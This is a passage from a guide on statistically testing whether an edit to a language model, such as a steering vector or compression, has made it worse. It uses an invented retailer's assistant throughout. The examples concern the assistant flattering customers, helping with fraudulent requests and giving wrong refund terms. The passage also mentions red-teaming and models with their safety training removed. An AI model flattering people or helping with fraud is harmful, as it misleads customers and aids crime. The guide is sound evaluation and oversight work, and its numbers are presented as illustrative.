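In an invented example, the retailer gives both versions the same 2,000 fraudulent requests. The baseline helps with 60 of them (3.0%) and the edited version with 78 (3.9%). If these were two separate samples, a difference at least this large in the wrong direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the test would narrowly fail to flag it. But the retailer can also compare the answers request by request. Both versions help with the same 44 requests, while the edited version newly helps with 34 and newly refuses 16. If the edit had made no overall difference, each of those 50 changes would be equally likely to go either way. Fifty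 coin tosses give 34 or more heads less than 1% of the time, so the result is strong evidence that the edit made the model more likely to help with fraud.

This is a one-sided version of McNemar's test (1947). Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use it in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether methods that make models cheaper to run have damaged them. They can attribute accuracy losses as small as 0.3% to real damage.

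How much pairing reduces the number of prompts needed depends on how often the two versions disagree. In the best case for the rise from 1% to 2%, the edited model fails wherever the baseline failed and on another 1% of prompts. The retailer then needs about 780 prompts instead of 2,300. Across 40 leaderboard comparisons, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the number needed by a little more than half. Kotawala also warns about a shortcut, easy to take with common sample-size calculators, that adjusts an unpaired figure for pairing but gives only half the prompts needed. In one example, it gives 515 prompts when 1,028 are needed.

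Paired results also reveal changes that cancel out in overall accuracy. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of them, but got different questions right in 128 of those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies correct answers that become wrong. As its title suggests, there is no general way to predict which answers these will be, so the retailer has to run both versions.

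Two precautions take little work. Since even an unedited model's answers vary, the retailer should run the baseline twice and measure how often the answers differ. It should also score old and new answers by the same rules. Singh rescored the same model outputs with a different rule for extracting the final answer, and measured accuracy on school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping prompts whose answers are unlikely to change, which let them cut one large benchmark by almost half. This makes sense for routine checks of compression but is riskier for a new steering vector, because nobody knows yet which answers it will change.

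### Sixty-seven tests at once

A regression test that covers many behaviours is likely to raise false alarms. If the retailer tests 67 behaviours at the 5% level and the edit has changed none of them, it should expect about three false alarms (67 × 0.05 = 3.35). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 97%.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each behaviour must then meet a threshold of 0.075%, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to 5% or less. This also makes real changes harder to detect, so finding a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 5,200 prompts per version instead of 2,300.

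Ong and colleagues used a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. Each of the 67 results has a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% times its rank divided by 67, and flags that result and every result ranked before it. The limit for the tenth-smallest p-value, for example, is about 0.75%.

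Correcting for false alarms suits the broad test, which is meant to show people where to look. It suits the few critical safety tests less well, because any such correction makes them more likely to miss real damage. The retailer should name those tests in advance, keep them few, and require evidence that the edit is safe rather than evidence that it is harmful.

### "No significant difference" is not enough

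Suppose the assistant helps with 1 of 50 fraudulent requests before an edit and 4 of 50 after it. The failure rate may have quadrupled, but the test is too small to tell. Because the difference isn't statistically significant, a hurried developer might report that the edit "had no significant effect on safety". A smaller test would have been even more likely to lead to that conclusion.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the edit has done unacceptable damage, and the edit passes only if the data rule this out. The retailer must first set a limit on acceptable damage, called the margin. If more failures are the only concern, the edit passes when the worst plausible increase, taken from a one-sided 95% confidence limit, is below the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. A small test now fails because it leaves too much uncertainty, so the developer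 has a reason to collect more data.

The number of paired prompts needed for 80% power is roughly

n = 6.18 × d / m²

where d is the share of prompts on which the versions disagree and m is the margin. If they disagree on 1% of the fraud prompts and the retailer will tolerate at most half a percentage point more failures, it needs 6.18 × 0.01/0.005², or about 2,500. Halving the margin would quadruple that. The formula also assumes that the edit makes no difference at all. If the true increase were already half the margin, the retailer would need four times as many prompts to show that it was acceptable.

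Singh uses this formula to produce tables for common benchmarks. Compressed models typically disagree with their originals on 14% of MMLU questions, so the table lists 2,164 as the number of questions required for a margin of two percentage points in either direction. This is somewhat too few, because the constant 6.18 is correct only for a one-sided test. Ruling out changes in both directions at 80% power requires a constant of 8.56, which raises the number to about 3,000.

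Singh found that none of 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original stated a numerical margin in advance. This is a much worse problem than a slightly low constant. Singh proposes that developers declare a margin, run the paired test, report how many individual answers changed, compare their sample size with the size required, and release the answers to each question. Any developer reporting on an internal edit could do the same.

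A difference can also be statistically significant and still acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well 12 models solved puzzles in English and Korean. Paired tests detected a difference for four of them, but it was never more than 4.8 percentage points, well within the study's margin of 10. A margin that wide may be reasonable for puzzles, but it would be far too wide for refusals of fraud, because an assistant that went from helping with 1% of fraudulent requests to helping with 10% would pass.

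When an edit must pass every one of several equivalence tests, the retailer doesn't need to correct for false alarms, but a harmless edit is more likely to fail. If each of five independent tests has 80% power, a completely harmless edit passes all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). For harmless edits to pass about four times in five, each test needs roughly 96% power, which takes nearly twice as many prompts.

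### Watching results as they arrive

After release, the retailer will want to check the results every day. Repeating an ordinary test each day raises the number of false alarms, because each repeat can produce one. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) offers a method that allows continuous checking. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the two versions' scores differ. If they don't, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The test reports a change when the stake reaches 20, and the chance of this ever happening without a real change is at most 1 in 20.

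The test can also include a tolerance so that small shifts don't trigger it. Richter and colleagues ran it without a tolerance on models whose safety training they had deliberately removed. It detected almost 80% of even the least-changed versions of Llama 3 8B, with false alarms below 5%. A few hundred prompts were often enough. Subtler edits would take longer to detect, and a stake that stays below 20 doesn't prove that two versions are equivalent.

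### Which earlier version to compare with

When each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, the losses can add up until the latest drug is much worse than the original. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

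In one simulation, each update lowered one of two accuracy measures by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the next update did the reverse. With a margin of five points, each update could pass when compared with the one before. But every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so after sixteen updates both would have fallen by 10 points.

Comparing every update with the original version prevents this, but software that has become much better can then lose nearly all of its gains and still pass. For this reason, a policy that compared updates only with the original did worst in another simulation, where the software improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Feng and colleagues' stricter policies compared each candidate with every version already approved, or allowed a few more errors in return for demonstrated improvements. Both limited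 the decline without blocking many good updates.

The retailer should keep every approved version's answers to the frozen prompts so that it can compare a new edit's answers with all of them without running the old models again.

### What the testing costs

Ong and colleagues' study gives an idea of how much computing is needed. They used 96 prompts with 20 outputs each, so testing one steering direction required 1,920 outputs and, across 67 behaviours, about 129,000 scores. That was enough to detect an average shift of 0.10 to 0.12 on their four-point scale.

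They report that, for each model, each of the six prompt sets took about 12 to 17 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) to generate the text and about 18 to score it. That comes to between 180 and 210 GPU-hours per model, or about three for each direction. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, a broad regression test of one vector on a small model would cost less than $10. A much larger model might cost ten or twenty times as much, which is still trivial for most companies. The design is too small to detect rare failures, but even tens of thousands of extra outputs, each scored on a single behaviour, would cost hundreds of dollars at most on a small model.

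Staff time is the larger expense, because people have to write realistic prompts, check the judge model against human opinion and read the answers that changed. Pairing also reduces this time. At two minutes per answer, reading 150 changed answers takes five hours, while reading 9,000 answers would take 300 hours.

Expert red-teaming, in which skilled people try to make the model misbehave and adapt as they go, is harder to scale down than a set of prompts. A tester who halves the prompts can calculate how much certainty is lost, but a red team given half the time to look for a new attack may find nothing, and nobody can say how much reassurance that provides.

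Kaur explains why the number of attempts is the wrong measure. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign would then be as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on an ordinary benchmark, where the unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.05%. If the team would break both models 90% of the time, its failure would give no evidence about which one it faced. These numbers are illustrative, and in practice a company rarely knows either rate.

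Richter and colleagues consider red-teaming and other large-scale evaluations too expensive for continuous monitoring. After an edit, a sensible compromise is to replay the attacks from the last red-teaming campaign, successful or not, and run an automated attack against the new version. The old attacks were designed for the baseline, so withstanding them is weaker evidence than withstanding a new campaign. The retailer should pay for a new campaign at each full revalidation, and sooner if an edit noticeably changes what the assistant refuses.

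### Deciding on the flattery edit

All the results in this example are invented. The retailer plans to subtract its flattery vector at layer 18 and is considering two strengths, α = −2 and α = −1. About 30% of the baseline's answers contain excessive praise. The assistant still receives only the current customer's records, so the retailer doesn't repeat the test for leaked order histories. It repeats the tests of refund terms and fraudulent requests, and adds tests for two side effects that seem likely: refusing ordinary requests and leaving out the next step.

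Before running anything, it sends the pass marks to a reviewer who didn't build the vector. For the four paired tests, it calculates the worst plausible increase in failures as

(b − c)/n + 1.645 √(b + c)/n

where b is the number of prompts on which only the edited version fails, c the number on which only the baseline fails, and n the total.

| Test | Pass mark | α = −2 | α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
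| Excessive praise, 1,000 conversations | At most 15% of answers | 6%: pass | 11%: pass |
| Helps with fraud, 3,000 prompts | Increase below 0.5 points | b = 45, c = 9; up to 1.6 points: fail | b = 14, c = 11; up to 0.4 points: pass |
| Wrong refund terms, 2,000 prompts | Increase below 1 point | b = 41, c = 22; up to 1.6 points: fail | b = 24, c = 20; up to 0.7 points: pass |
| Refuses ordinary requests, 2,000 prompts | Increase below 1 point | b = 15, c = 13; up to 0.5 points: pass | b = 12, c = 10; up to 0.5 points: pass |
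| Omits the next step, 1,000 prompts | Increase below 3 points | b = 97, c = 28; up to 8.7 points: fail | b = 38, c = 25; up to 2.6 points: pass |

The stronger setting removes more flattery, but the retailer rejects it because it also raises the number of fraudulent requests the assistant helps with from 30 to 66 of 3,000. A team that tested only for flattery would have chosen the stronger setting.

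The weaker setting passes every test, but the retailer has now tried two strengths and kept the better one, so the result may partly reflect luck. The retailer therefore repeats the fraud and refund tests at α = −1 with fresh prompts. On 3,000 new fraud prompts, the edited model helps with 16 that the original refused and refuses 12 that the original helped with, so the largest plausible increase in how often it helps with fraud is again about 0.4 percentage points. It also passes the refund test.

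The broad regression test flags nine of 67 behaviours after correction. Most are changes in style, such as shorter answers and fewer examples. One is a small drop in empathy, so two staff members read 40 replies to angry customers. They find the new replies brisker but not rude, and add empathy to the list of behaviours to watch. The team also reruns its old attacks, and none that failed before the edit succeeds after it.

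The retailer has seen none of the findings that call for full revalidation, so it releases the edit at α = −1 to one customer in twenty. At a million conversations a month, the edited model handles about 12,000 in the first week. Staff read 500 of them, chosen at random, and find no serious failure, which puts the rate of serious failures below about 0.6%. The retailer can't use all 12,000 to claim a rate below 0.025%, because nobody read the other 11,500. It has already agreed to set α to zero if anyone confirms a leaked order or a dangerous answer. After a second week with no serious failure found, it extends the edit to everyone.

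In March the retailer wants to add a second vector to shorten answers. It tests the two vectors together against both the January release and the original baseline. The half-point limit on fraud still applies to the two edits combined, and the flattery edit may already have used up some of it.
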